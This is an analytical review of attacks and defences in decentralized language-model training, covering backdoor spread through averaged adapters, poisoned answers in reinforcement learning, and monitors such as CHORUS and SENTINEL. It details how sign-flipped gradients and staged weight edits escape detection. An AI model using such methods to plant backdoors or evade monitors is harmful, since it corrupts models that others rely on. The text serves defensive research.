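In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how a backdoor spreads through repeated averaging of weights. Sixteen participants fine-tuned a language model without a server, each on private data. They kept the original model fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. For a large table of weights W₀, the adapter adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so the model uses W₀ + BA, apart from a scaling factor. Each adapter was about 80 megabytes. In each of 24 rounds, every participant exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged the three it received with its own.

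One of the sixteen participants was dishonest and poisoned 15 or 30 per cent of its own training examples, depending on the dataset, so that its model would refuse harmless requests containing a trigger word. It also ignored the adapters it received, so they did not weaken its backdoor. The other fifteen trained on no poisoned examples, but by the end the attacker's direct neighbours refused, on average, between 48 and 63 per cent of requests with the trigger, across two datasets and two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The worst-affected honest participant refused 78 per cent.

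In the setting that Biswas and colleagues followed round by round, the neighbours behaved almost like clean models for about ten rounds, and then their refusal rate climbed past 50 per cent. The backdoor may need to reach a certain strength in the weights before it has a visible effect, although the attacker was also still training its own adapter during those rounds, which may explain the delay. Either way, testing the model's behaviour early in a run could give false reassurance.

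In the CHORUS defence, receivers test each adapter by prompting it before they average it, and they don't need to know the backdoor's trigger. In one test, a receiver shows the model an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word is refused, then makes another request containing the same word. A model with a backdoored adapter is far more likely to copy the refusal than one with a clean adapter. The receivers share their results and reject the adapter if a majority of them saw refusals in more than 25 per cent of trials.

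The other test is for a memorised refusal. The receivers prompt the adapter with helpful examples only and collect sentences that recur in its answers. They then measure how much more probable each sentence becomes when an example in the prompt contains it. The increase is large for a clean model but small for one that has memorised the sentence, because the sentence was already probable. Each receiver divides the increase for the suspect adapter by the increase for its own, and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. For one refusal sentence, the log-probability per token rose by 1.07 in a receiver's model and fell by 0.08 in the attacker's, which gives a ratio of −0.07.

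The two tests together caught the attacker's adapter in every round of every run. The neighbours' refusal rate fell to at most 2.2 per cent, close to that of participants who knew from the start which adapter to reject. On Llama 2 with one dataset, either test alone would have missed 8 to 10 per cent of the poisoned adapters. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. The extra messages were small, but the prompting made each run take three to four times as long.

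Biswas and colleagues compared this with AlignIns, a method that rejects updates whose direction or pattern of signs differs from the rest. AlignIns rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and still missed between 3 and 25 per cent of the attacker's. Honest adapters differed because the participants had different data, and with only three neighbours, one always looks like an outlier. AlignIns was designed for a server that sees every update, so this was a harsh test, but it shows that outlier detection can work poorly in a small group with dissimilar data.

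CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest, so a participant with three neighbours can tolerate only one attacker among them. Its tests look specifically for refusals and fixed sentences, but Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor made the model answer harmful requests in many different ways, so neither test would have an obvious target. A receiver must also run the whole model to prompt it, which a participant holding a single pipeline stage cannot do.

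### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

When participants share written answers instead of gradients or weights, there are no vectors to clip or take a median of. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, four participants each trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on maths or programming problems, and one of the four was dishonest. Each round, the group worked on 32 problems with 12 answers each, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

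The training method compares each answer's score r with the other scores for the same problem:

advantage = (r − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every word of the answer more probable. Suppose that six of the twelve answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. Then μ and σ are both 0.5, and each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If the dishonest participant wrote three of the six correct ones, half of the text that the models learn to imitate is its own, although it supplied only a quarter of the answers. Early in training, when honest models often fail, its share could be larger still.

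Besides the inserted phrase and the software library described earlier, the researchers taught honest models that 2 and 2 make 5. This worked about 90 per cent of the time. The scoring program did not detect this because the final answers were still correct. Another attack more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run. Hiding the correct answers from participants did not help, because an attacker can usually use the model to work them out.

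How the group divides the problems affects how much harm a small minority can do. When everyone answered the same problems, the inserted phrase failed to spread if the dishonest share was very low. When each participant chose its own problems and wrote all twelve answers to them, honest answers never competed with the poisoned ones, and the arithmetic attack lost little strength at lower shares.

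Blagoev and colleagues' less computationally demanding defence works only if all participants have the same model. Each participant runs a received answer through its own copy and checks that every token is among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the software library, which the model was unlikely to generate unprompted. It did not stop the false sum, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation, or the long answers, because the model had generated them itself.

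The other defence, a separate judge, cancels an answer's reward if it finds something wrong. The judge had 14 billion weights, about nine times as many as the models in training. It stopped the phrase and the library completely. The false sum still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers got through.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. It accepted 86 per cent of answers with the inserted phrase when it gave only a verdict, and 3.75 per cent when it had to reason step by step. But reasoning step by step also led it to reject about a quarter of good answers taken from the dataset. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96 per cent of the good answers but also 37 per cent of those with the phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge. Blagoev and colleagues note that an answer could include text designed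 to do so, and leave that for future work.

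## Detecting false messages by comparing them with normal ones

Robust aggregation suits weight gradients because the replicas of a stage all estimate the direction in which their shared weights should move, and only one combined estimate is needed. Activations should differ between replicas because each replica processes a different text. In the four-by-eight example, the eight participants in stage 2 process eight texts at a time, and stage 3 needs the activations for each text separately. A median of the eight would not represent any of the texts, and the last stage would compare a prediction based on that median with the next tokens of one particular text. Activation gradients have the same problem, since each one describes how a particular activation should change.

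A coordinator can still check whether each message looks normal. SENTINEL, the defence that Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at Pluralis, does this without repeating any participant's calculations.

### How a verifier judges a message

SENTINEL relies on trusted verifiers that see every message between stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations that the stage sends, and another of its activation gradients. After every step it updates each average:

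m ← βm + (1 − β)x̄

Here x̄ is the mean of the messages that the verifier accepted from the stage's replicas in that step. In the main experiments, β was 0.9 for activations, which halves a message's influence in about seven steps, and 0.8 for gradients, which halves it in about three. The verifier compares each new message with the average from the previous step, so the message cannot affect the average it is compared with.

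It measures the difference in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the numbers in the message and those in m
- the straight-line distance between the two vectors, adjusted for their size
- the share of numbers whose sign differs from the sign in m
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of numbers onto random lines and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other

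An honest message is not especially close to the average, because an average over many texts resembles none of them. The verifier therefore asks whether the distance is a usual one. It takes the distances it has accepted over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles: a quarter of the distances lie below q₁, half below q₂ and three quarters below q₃. A message with distance D fails if

|D − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

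Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and k is 3. Distances between 0.4 and 1.6 pass. A message at 1.7 fails because it is too far from the average, and one at 0.3 fails because it is too close. The lower limit stops a lazy participant from sending the average back. A message fails the check if it fails on any one of the four measures.

The verifier also adjusts k during training. It raises k in small steps if too many of the recently accepted distances fall outside the limits, and lowers it again if hardly any do. For activations, the target in the main experiments was one false alarm in 10,000. But 100 steps with eight replicas give at most 800 distances, so a single one outside the limits exceeds the target. In practice, the limits must therefore stay close to the most extreme distance the verifier has recently accepted.

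Both the running average and the mixture of measures matter. When Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0, so that the verifier compared each message only with the current average, it caught every attacker, but only 23.1 per cent of its accusations were correct (24 out of 104). The thirteen stages that could contain attackers had 104 participants in total, so the verifier seems to have accused all of them. With both kinds of attack at once, three of the four measures failed badly when used alone, with final losses between 6.3 and 10.3. The fourth, the average absolute difference, did nearly as well alone as all four together, with a final loss of 3.88 against 3.83.

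### What happens after a message fails

A false activation makes every later message in the same pipeline abnormal too. If (2,3) sends one, the honest participant (3,3) will send an abnormal activation to stage 4, and a naive verifier would flag both participants. SENTINEL's verifiers therefore notify each other of tainted messages, which are those that depend on a suspect one. They don't count a tainted message against its sender or include it in the running average.

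The verifiers still deliver the suspect activation, so that the pipeline keeps running and the participants notice nothing. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the activation gradients in that pipeline with the stored average gradient. If (2,3) instead sends a false gradient, the forward pass was correct, so only the stages before (2,3) receive the average gradient.

The repair is partial, because (3,3) still calculates its weight gradient from a false input. The stored average is also a poor estimate of the correct values for any particular text. Dolatabadi and colleagues saw no effect on training, because the other pipelines continued to supply useful gradients, but they leave open which substitute would be best.

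Each failure counts as a strike, and the verifier permanently bans a participant after five. It bans a participant immediately if a message is far outside the limits, and it removes a strike after a long enough run of normal messages. If more than half of a stage's remaining participants fail in the same step, the verifier treats this as a natural change in the data or the model and cancels those strikes. An attacking majority would also benefit from this rule, which is one reason SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage.

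### Most false activations are easy to catch

The main experiments used the 0.6-billion-weight model described earlier, with 16 stages of eight replicas. Two of the 26 dishonest participants probably never attacked, because the attackers started in groups of six and the detection percentages fit a total of 24. The table gives the share of attackers caught and the final loss with SENTINEL running. The loss without an attack was 3.82.

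| False message | Caught, as activation | Final loss | Caught, as gradient | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 100% | 3.83 |
| All ones | 100% | 3.82 | 100% | 3.82 |
| Random numbers with standard deviation 1 | 100% | 3.83 | 100% | 3.82 |
| Random numbers scaled to the true message | 100% | 3.83 | 79% | 3.94 |
| The message from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 100% | 3.83 |
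| True message plus noise | 92% | 3.83 | 100% | 3.83 |
| True message with every sign flipped | 100% | 3.82 | 0% | 3.89 |
| True message with 1% of signs flipped at random | 100% | 3.83 | 0% | 3.99 |

This is an impressive result for activations, since several of these attacks had at least doubled the loss when nobody was checking. Most bans came six or seven steps after the attack began, about as soon as the five-strike rule allows. Gradients of all ones were so large that they led to a ban after one step. False accusations were rare. The percentages correspond to three honest participants wrongly accused when the attackers sent old activations, and four when they added noise to true ones.

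### Gradients with altered signs

SENTINEL detected none of the attackers who flipped the signs of their gradients, whether they flipped every sign or a random 1, 10 or 30 per cent. The final losses were between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as with no defence.

The geometry suggests why. Write g for an honest gradient and m for the running average. The squared distances from m to the honest gradient and to its mirror image are

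‖g − m‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖m‖² − 2g·m

‖−g − m‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖m‖² + 2g·m

The distances of an honest gradient g and its flipped copy −g from the average m differ only through g·m, which measures how far g and m point the same way. Gradients from different texts have little in common, so they mostly cancel out in the average. If g has length 1, m has length 0.1 and g·m is 0.01, the honest gradient is 0.995 from the average and the flipped one is 1.015 from it, a difference of 2 per cent. SENTINEL's limits for gradients were never closer than 5 per cent to the median, so the flipped gradient would pass. Counting signs wouldn't help much either, because an honest gradient would agree with such an average on only slightly more than half of its signs. Flipped activations are easy to detect because activations have a large part in common.

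The undetected attack raised the loss by 0.17. In the same set of experiments, doubling the model's size to 1.2 billion weights lowered the loss without an attack by about 0.10, to 3.72. At least in these short runs, the attack therefore more than cancelled the gain from doubling the model's size, which makes it hard to accept Dolatabadi and colleagues' argument that attacks which escape detection do little damage.

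On another collection of web text, the verifiers did react when attackers flipped 1 per cent of the gradient signs. They caught four of the 24 attackers, after about 1,500 steps on average, but also accused 29 honest participants. The final loss was 3.99, worse than the 3.96 reached with SENTINEL switched off.

SENTINEL keeps one average for a whole stage. A fairly simple improvement may be for a verifier to also average each participant's own gradients over time. Averaging n messages shrinks the random differences between texts by a factor of √n but leaves any consistent shift unchanged. In the example above, the random part would shrink to a length of about 0.05 after 400 messages, while the honest and flipped averages would be 0.2 apart. Karimireddy and colleagues used the same principle for weight gradients.

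### Mixed attacks, larger models and random routes

In a harder test, three of the eight replicas in each of thirteen stages were dishonest. All 39 began attacking at the same time, each with a randomly assigned direction and method. SENTINEL flagged 36 of them and wrongly flagged seven of the 65 honest participants in those stages. The loss was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack. Results on two other text datasets were similar.

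Further runs used different models and training lengths. In the table, "correct accusations" is the share of accused participants who were attackers.

| Run | Attacks | Attackers caught | Correct accusations | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, 5,000 steps | both directions | 92% | 84% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| 0.6 billion weights, 30,000 steps | both directions, one attacker at a time | 86% | 76% | 3.36 | 3.35 |
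| Llama 4 design, 0.4 billion | activations | 92% | 74% | 3.62 | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 1 billion | activations | 97% | 95% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3 design, 4 billion | activations | 69% | 95% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

The model with 4 billion weights had 22 stages and 176 participants. Nearly a third of its attackers escaped detection, and the loss was 0.05 higher than in a clean run. The attackers falsified only activations, which SENTINEL handles best, and the model was trained on only one token for every eight of its weights. The run shows that the method can operate on a model of this size, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a full training run.

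SENTINEL also needs tuning for each model. On a model with 1.2 billion weights and with less careful tuning, it caught every participant that sent old activations, but only 37.5 per cent of its accusations were correct. Accusing everyone would have given the same result, since 37.5 per cent of the participants in those stages were attackers. It caught nobody who added noise to true activations or gradients, and the noise in the gradients raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.81. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the false alarms need to be reduced.

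SENTINEL remained reliable when up to 60 per cent of the attackers acted at the same time, but above that false accusations rose sharply. With three attackers among eight replicas, that is fewer than two per stage. The theory assumes an honest majority, but the method can become less reliable well before attackers are in the majority.

Under SWARM's random routing, 32 trainers acted as verifiers for 128 rented machines, and each trainer kept its own running averages. The trainers shared a tally of strikes, so a participant couldn't escape by spreading its false messages among them. Training ran for 2,500 steps without diverging. SENTINEL made no false accusations, and it caught 75 per cent of the attackers when they falsified only gradients and 67 per cent when they falsified messages in both directions. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks too weak to matter. They also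 found that replacing tainted gradients with zeros worked better in this experiment than replacing them with the stored average.

With random routing, one undetected attacker eventually sends messages through every trainer and can distort all their averages. Honest participants in the attacker's stage then begin to look abnormal. With fixed routes, the worst case is that the participants in one pipeline are wrongly accused.

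Dolatabadi and colleagues also combined SENTINEL with robust averaging of the weight gradients, using Krum in one run and Bulyan, a stricter related method, in another. Under mixed attacks the losses were 3.87 and 3.88, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL with plain averaging on the same text. The methods can evidently run together with only a small increase in loss. The attackers falsified only the messages between stages, so the test does not measure how well the combination resists false weight gradients.

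### An attacker who knows the method

A defence that works against standard attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL for this weakness with the out-of-date averages mentioned earlier. The attacker computes its average with the same β as the verifier and sends a copy that is 22 steps old for activations and 11 steps old for gradients. SENTINEL caught every such attacker without a false accusation, and the final losses were 3.84 and 3.82. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the attacker cannot control the true average when most participants are honest, because its messages make up only part of that average.

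This test is useful, but the attacker is easier to catch than it sounds because its message, unlike any honest one, contains nothing about the current text. An attacker would be harder to catch if it started from the correct message and looked for a harmful change that none of the four measures would detect. The sign-flipped gradients show that such changes exist, and the attacker needed no knowledge of SENTINEL to make them.

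### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a share γ of a stage's participants is dishonest, and each adds an error of length at most ε to its activation. Let τ be the largest deviation that the verifier tolerates, and K the fastest rate at which its distance measure can change when a message changes. They conclude that an attacker can stay undetected only if

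ε ≤ τ/(K(1 + γ))

Multiplying this limit by γ, and by the amplification factor G discussed earlier, gives a limit ζ on the error in the stage's average weight gradient:

ζ = γGτ/(K(1 + γ))

The theorem then bounds the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T steps of training. With the constants gathered into A, B and C, the bound has the form

average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ A/T + Bζ² + C

The term A/T shrinks toward zero as training goes on, and C comes from the randomness of training on samples of text. The attackers contribute Bζ². Halving the tolerance τ halves ζ and cuts their contribution to a quarter, but causes more false alarms. Training therefore approaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and the size of that region depends on τ.

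The first step of the argument does not prove that a large error will be noticed. K is an upper limit on how fast the distance can change, which proves only that a small enough error will pass unnoticed. Suppose the running average is (0, 0) and the honest message is (3, 4), at a distance of 5. The message (−3, −4) is also at a distance of 5, so the verifier cannot distinguish them by distance, although the error has a length of 10. The proof would need to guarantee that the distance grows whenever the error does, and the experiments with flipped gradients suggest that no such guarantee holds for SENTINEL's measures. The theorem also covers a simpler optimiser than AdamW and a fixed τ, whereas the experiments used AdamW and moving limits.

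Even a complete proof would not rule out backdoors, because a backdoored model can still satisfy the theorem's bound. The loss in the theorem is an average over the training text. If one sequence in a million contained a trigger, and the loss on that sequence rose by 5, the average would rise by only 0.000005. If the trigger never appeared in the training text, the average would not change.

### How many attackers random assignment can absorb

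SENTINEL's other guarantee is the lemma given earlier, which limits the number of attackers, b, under random assignment. For p stages with d replicas each and an allowed failure probability e, the limit is

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/e))

The main experimental set-up has d = 8 and p = 16. With a 1 per cent allowed chance of failure (e = 0.01), the first term is 64 and the second is about 87, so the limit is negative and the lemma gives no guarantee even against a single attacker.

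With 100 replicas per stage, the terms are 800 and about 307, so the lemma allows 492 attackers among 1,600 participants, or 31 per cent. The limit is higher with large stages because the share of attackers in a random group of 100 rarely differs much from the share in the whole population, while in a random group of eight it often does.

Counting the possible assignments directly again gives a better result. With eight attackers among 128 participants, every stage has an honest majority about 99.3 per cent of the time. With nine, the figure falls just below 99 per cent. Eight is still only about 6 per cent of the participants. In the mixed test, 39 of the 128 were dishonest, but the researchers had placed exactly three in each of 13 of the 16 stages. If they had scattered the 39 at random over all 16, the chance of an honest majority in every stage would have been at most about 3 per cent.

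Dolatabadi and colleagues defend the high proportion of attackers as standard practice in research on Byzantine participants, and regard it as a stress test rather than a forecast. That is reasonable for testing the detector, but a coordinator with eight replicas per stage can't infer from such a test that a run open to anyone would survive if 30 per cent of participants were dishonest.

### The machines that must be trusted

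Verifiers are cheap because they need only ordinary processors. At the cloud prices given earlier, the 32 trainers in the SWARM test would cost about $5 an hour, compared with about $155 for 128 participants. SWARM's trainers already carry every message, so checking messages there adds no traffic. Dolatabadi and colleagues also point out that the coordinator already has to trust the trainers, since they handle the training text. The arrangement is less convenient where participants send messages directly to each other, as they did in Pluralis' own run in September 2026, because the verifiers would need another way to see the traffic.

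The honest participants would cost about $45 in total at the same hourly price, nine times as much as the verifiers. In the experiments, all 24 participants in the first stage and the last two were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues also recommend one trusted participant in each of the other stages, which brings the total to 37 out of 128. The coordinator can save little on the first and last stages, because checks in the middle stages would not detect a change to the text or the correct answers.

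They argue that an honest warm-up is compatible with open training because developers commonly begin in a controlled environment until training is stable. In their example, the coordinator of a 40-stage model starts with 40 machines of its own and later admits 280 volunteers, so it ends up controlling an eighth of the machines. The trusted pipeline can also continue training if volunteers leave. But one pipeline is an eighth as fast as eight, so a warm-up of 1,000 steps takes as long as 8,000 later steps. This delay would be minor in a run of several hundred thousand steps but serious in a short fine-tuning run. Skipping the warm-up is risky because false accusations were common in the experiments until about step 1,000.

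### Would SENTINEL notice a backdoor?

Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor from a single stage with almost no effect on the loss. Gensyn took this as a sign that verifiers that learn what normal training looks like may provide no security, but it did not name such a verifier or describe a test of one in its blog post. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL against disruption and do not claim that it stops backdoors, which they list among the remaining threats. They also warn that it may not generalise to every attack strategy. Their position is therefore closer to Gensyn's than the wording of the blog post suggests.

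SENTINEL might still catch such an attack by chance, but neither paper tests this, because Ersoy and colleagues used no verifier and Dolatabadi and colleagues planted no backdoor. The discussion below is inference from how the two methods work.

The attacker in the experiment held the only copy of its stage, which is the worst case for SENTINEL. It changed its weights in ten equal portions, 25 steps apart. With β = 0.9, only about 7 per cent of the old running average is left after 25 steps, and the rest comes from the attacker. By the time each portion arrived, the average would mostly reflect the previous one, so the verifier would never compare the fully changed messages with the original average.

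Seven honest replicas would make detection more likely, since they would hold the average near its proper value while the attacker moved away from it. The gap would be noticeable only if it were large enough compared with the ordinary differences between texts, and nobody has published that measurement. The trigger is absent from ordinary training text, so the verifier would have to detect a side effect of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. Averaging each participant's messages, as suggested above for flipped gradients, might reveal a constant side effect that is too small to see in a single message.

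A direct test need not take much computing, because the model in the backdoor experiment has only one billion weights. A researcher could run the original and altered versions of its second stage on the same finance conversations and calculate SENTINEL's four distances for both. Ideally this would be someone outside both companies, since each has a commercial interest in the result. Gensyn also works on verification by repeating calculations, so it benefits if statistical monitoring is shown to be inadequate. Pluralis's business depends on people believing that strangers can safely train a model together in a pipeline.

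A defence can monitor what a model does instead of the numbers it produces. CHORUS, the 2026 defence for adapters described earlier, prompts each adapter before accepting it. Biswas and colleagues used it to keep the rate of triggered refusals below 10 per cent for even the worst-affected honest participant. A verifier between two stages can't prompt the model, because it receives only vectors. But a coordinator that follows Dolatabadi and colleagues' advice and keeps a trusted participant in every stage has a complete copy of the model, which it can prompt at any time. If the replicas average gradients, the coordinator can also release that copy as the finished model.

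## Checking work by repeating or proving it

A verifier can check a participant's work by repeating the calculation or by requiring a proof that the participant did it correctly. Neither method depends on what normal messages look like. SENTINEL's statistical monitoring never caught a gradient with every sign flipped, but either method would reject it because it differs from the correct result.

### What a check has to cover

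Write θ_t for the weights of a participant such as (2,3) before step t, S_t for those weights together with the optimiser's running averages, and a_t for the activations and activation gradients it receives. F stands for running its layers forwards and backwards, and U for the optimiser's update with the averaged weight gradient ḡ_t. An honest participant follows two rules:

messages sent = F(θ_t, a_t)

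S_{t+1} = U(S_t, ḡ_t)

Ersoy and colleagues' attacker obeyed the first rule but broke the second, since it computed correct messages from altered weights. In the example with three weights, stage 2 starts with a weight of 2, which an honest update changes to 1.99. If the stage instead changes the weight to 2.5 and receives an input of 1, it sends 2.5. A verifier that asks for the current weight and repeats the multiplication will find nothing wrong. To detect the change, it has to know that the weight was 2 a step earlier and that the correct update would have made it 1.99.

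The participant must therefore commit to its state before it knows whether anyone will check it. It can do this by publishing a hash of S_t at each step, starting from weights that everyone knows. The hash has to cover the running averages as well as the weights. Otherwise an attacker could alter the momentum, and the next update would carry that change into the weights even if it was calculated correctly.

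The record also needs hashes of the messages received, preferably signed by their senders, so that (2,3) cannot invent an input that would justify a false output. For the first and last stages, it needs a hash of the text the coordinator assigned, so that a participant that swaps in its own text fails the check. But if the assigned text was already poisoned, an honest participant trains on it, and repeating the calculation gives the same result.

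### Duplicated layers

Lu and colleagues proposed a defence in which each stage repeats the work of the stage before it. For example, stage 3 stores a copy of stage 2's layers next to its own. Stage 2 sends its input along with its output, and stage 3 runs the copied layers on that input to check whether the outputs match.

Stage 2 could still make up an input and process it correctly. To prevent this, stage 1 sends its output directly to stage 3 as well as to stage 2, and stage 3 compares the two versions. Lu and colleagues call this extra link a jumping connection. The backward pass has a matching check in the opposite direction.

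A mismatch shows that somebody is dishonest but not who, since stage 3 may be making a false accusation. With direct connections, the suspects are stages 1, 2 and 3. Lu and colleagues narrow the suspects to stages 2 and 3 by sending all messages through a trusted central server, which has the activation that stage 1 actually sent. The server then skips both suspects for that piece of text and passes stage 1's activation straight to stage 4, so training continues without stopping to repeat the step.

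This was tested on six-machine pipelines in which one middle stage flipped the signs of its activations in half the steps. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning.

| Model and text | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights, abstracts | 22.6 | 602 | 19.3 |
| OPT, 350 million weights, web pages | 41.4 | 3,564 | 34.9 |
| Bloom, 560 million weights, abstracts | 67.2 | 1,683 | 22.5 |
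| Bloom, 560 million weights, web pages | 122 | 3,985 | 61.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, abstracts | 35.3 | 185 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, web pages | 53.4 | 2,435 | 36.6 |
| Bloom, 7 billion weights, abstracts | 59.1 | 818 | 27.9 |
| Bloom, 7 billion weights, web pages | 103 | 3,077 | 52.6 |

The defence prevented the collapse. The defended models also performed better than the clean ones in every row, probably because of the overfitting described earlier. The table therefore cannot show how much the defence would reduce a well-trained model's performance.

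In the 2024 conference version, Lu and colleagues describe the method as a "100% detection strategy". This claim holds if the checking stage is honest and both machines get the same numbers. If one owner controls stages 2 and 3, they can make stage 3 approve whatever stage 2 sends. The test machines also had four types of GPU, which round differently, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. The preprint doesn't specify a tolerance for these rounding differences.

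Duplicated layers should also detect a stage that secretly edits its weights, although Lu and colleagues did not test this. Stage 3 can keep its copy of stage 2's layers up to date without receiving weights from stage 2, because it has stage 2's input and computes the activation gradient that stage 2 receives. If stage 2 edits its weights, its outputs stop matching those of the copy. The method does not cover swapped text, because it assumes that the first and last stages are honest.

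Checking another stage roughly doubles the computation and memory a stage needs. In the four-by-eight example, a stage's weights, gradients and running averages take up about 30 gigabytes, so a participant would need about 60. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed with this kind of checking at 6,483 tokens a second, compared with 12,966 with SENTINEL. The first figure is exactly half the second, and they present the comparison as conceptual, so it is not a measurement of Lu and colleagues' system. The comparison also leaves out network traffic, which matters on a slow connection because the server sends each stage two activations instead of one.

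### Random spot checks

Checking only some of the steps is cheaper. If a verifier checks each step with probability q, and a participant cheats in k steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A participant who alters ten steps has a 40 per cent chance of being caught if 5 per cent of steps are checked at random, and an 89 per cent chance if 20 per cent are checked. At the 5 per cent rate, a participant would have to alter 90 steps before the chance of detection reached 99 per cent.

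Ten is a realistic number, because Ersoy and colleagues' attacker split its prepared change into ten edits. In the steps between, it followed both rules, starting from weights it had already altered. A coordinator that checked 5 per cent of the steps would probably have missed all ten edits. The formula also assumes that the verifier picks steps independently. If it picked a few long blocks instead, all ten edits might fall into one block, and the chance of catching any of them would drop to 5 per cent.

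The participant must not know in advance which steps the verifier will check. Gorbunov and colleagues' method, designed for training in which each participant holds a full copy of the model, meets this condition by choosing validators at random after everyone has published hashes of their gradients.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for pipelines because some attacks damage the model within a few steps. If 5 per cent of steps are checked, a participant that sends false activations in every step has a 77 per cent chance of getting through the first five unchecked, and the first check comes after 20 steps on average. This is a sound argument against relying on spot checks alone, but a coordinator that keeps checkpoints can return to one from before the attack, losing some training time but not the model. Delay matters less for backdoors, because a planted behaviour harms nobody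 until people use the model. A check days later is still in time if the coordinator has kept the records and has not yet released the weights.

Sampling also catches false messages and swapped text at the same rate per altered step, as long as the record includes hashes of the messages and text. The verifier repeats about 5 per cent of the original computation, but participants have to keep records of every step because any step may be checked. Some coordinators add deposits and penalties so that even a small chance of detection deters cheating.

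### Two providers and a referee

Spot checks need a trusted verifier that can repeat a whole step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Gensyn that requires far less work from the trusted party. A client gives the same training job to two untrusted providers and accepts the results if they agree. If they disagree, a trusted referee finds where their calculations first differ and repeats only that operation.

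Suppose the job has 10,000 steps, and each provider saves a checkpoint every hundred steps. The referee asks for the hashes and finds that the providers' hashes match at step 6,300 but differ at step 6,400. Both providers then repeat those hundred steps and hash the state after each one, which shows that they first disagreed after step 6,342. Repeating the segment takes about 1 per cent of the original work. The main burden is storage. For a model of 8 billion weights, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. Saving only 20 reduces this to a few hundred gigabytes, but the providers may then have to repeat up to 6 per cent of the run.

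A training step is itself a long list of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the providers publish hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry where they differ. There are three possibilities:

- The providers name different operations. The referee compares them with the model's specification.
- The providers name different inputs. The referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint, the training text or an earlier operation on which both agreed.
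- The providers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. The referee obtains the inputs and repeats the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. An honest provider always wins a dispute, but if both providers submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

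Repeating a whole training job and comparing the results catches an edit to the weights, a false number passed between layers, or training on the wrong text, because any of these makes the results differ. This takes at least twice the original computation, plus whatever is needed to make honest machines agree exactly.

### Making different chips agree

Two honest machines with different chips usually don't get identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between chips. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

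A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and different models of GPU split it differently, so their results differ slightly. These differences grow during training, and even one changed digit gives a completely different hash. Without a remedy, two honest providers would end up in a dispute at almost the first step, and the referee would have to declare one of them dishonest.

Arun and colleagues' remedy is RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. When it multiplies two matrices, it can calculate the entries of the result in parallel, but it always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. This fixed order leaves some of the GPU idle, particularly when the matrices are small.

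*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets the chips add numbers in any order. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the result after each layer. Two machines then nearly always agree. They differ only when the true value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor who repeats the work rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU throughout the training of an image classifier and the fine-tuning of a small GPT-2.

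| Method | Training task | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| RepOps | DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| RepOps | Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| RepOps | Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| RepOps | Llama, 8 billion weights, adapters only | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| Recorded rounding | ResNet-50 and GPT-2, 23 and 117 million weights | three older types of GPU | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |

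On the T4, which is closer than the A100 to what a volunteer might own, the 1-billion-weight model took nearly five times as long to train with RepOps. All the RepOps tests used 32-bit numbers. Developers often train large models with 16-bit numbers, which are faster, so the slowdown compared with an ordinary run could be greater.

Recorded rounding is quicker but needs a lot of storage. The logs for GPT-2 took 18 to 22 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. (Arun and colleagues attribute the figure to the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, but Srivastava and colleagues used the one with 117 million.) Log size grows with the number of tokens, so a step of about a million tokens, as in the four-by-eight example, would produce roughly 40 gigabytes even for the smaller model. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor had to copy only about 20 roundings per step, but nobody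 yet knows how to predict which ones will be needed.

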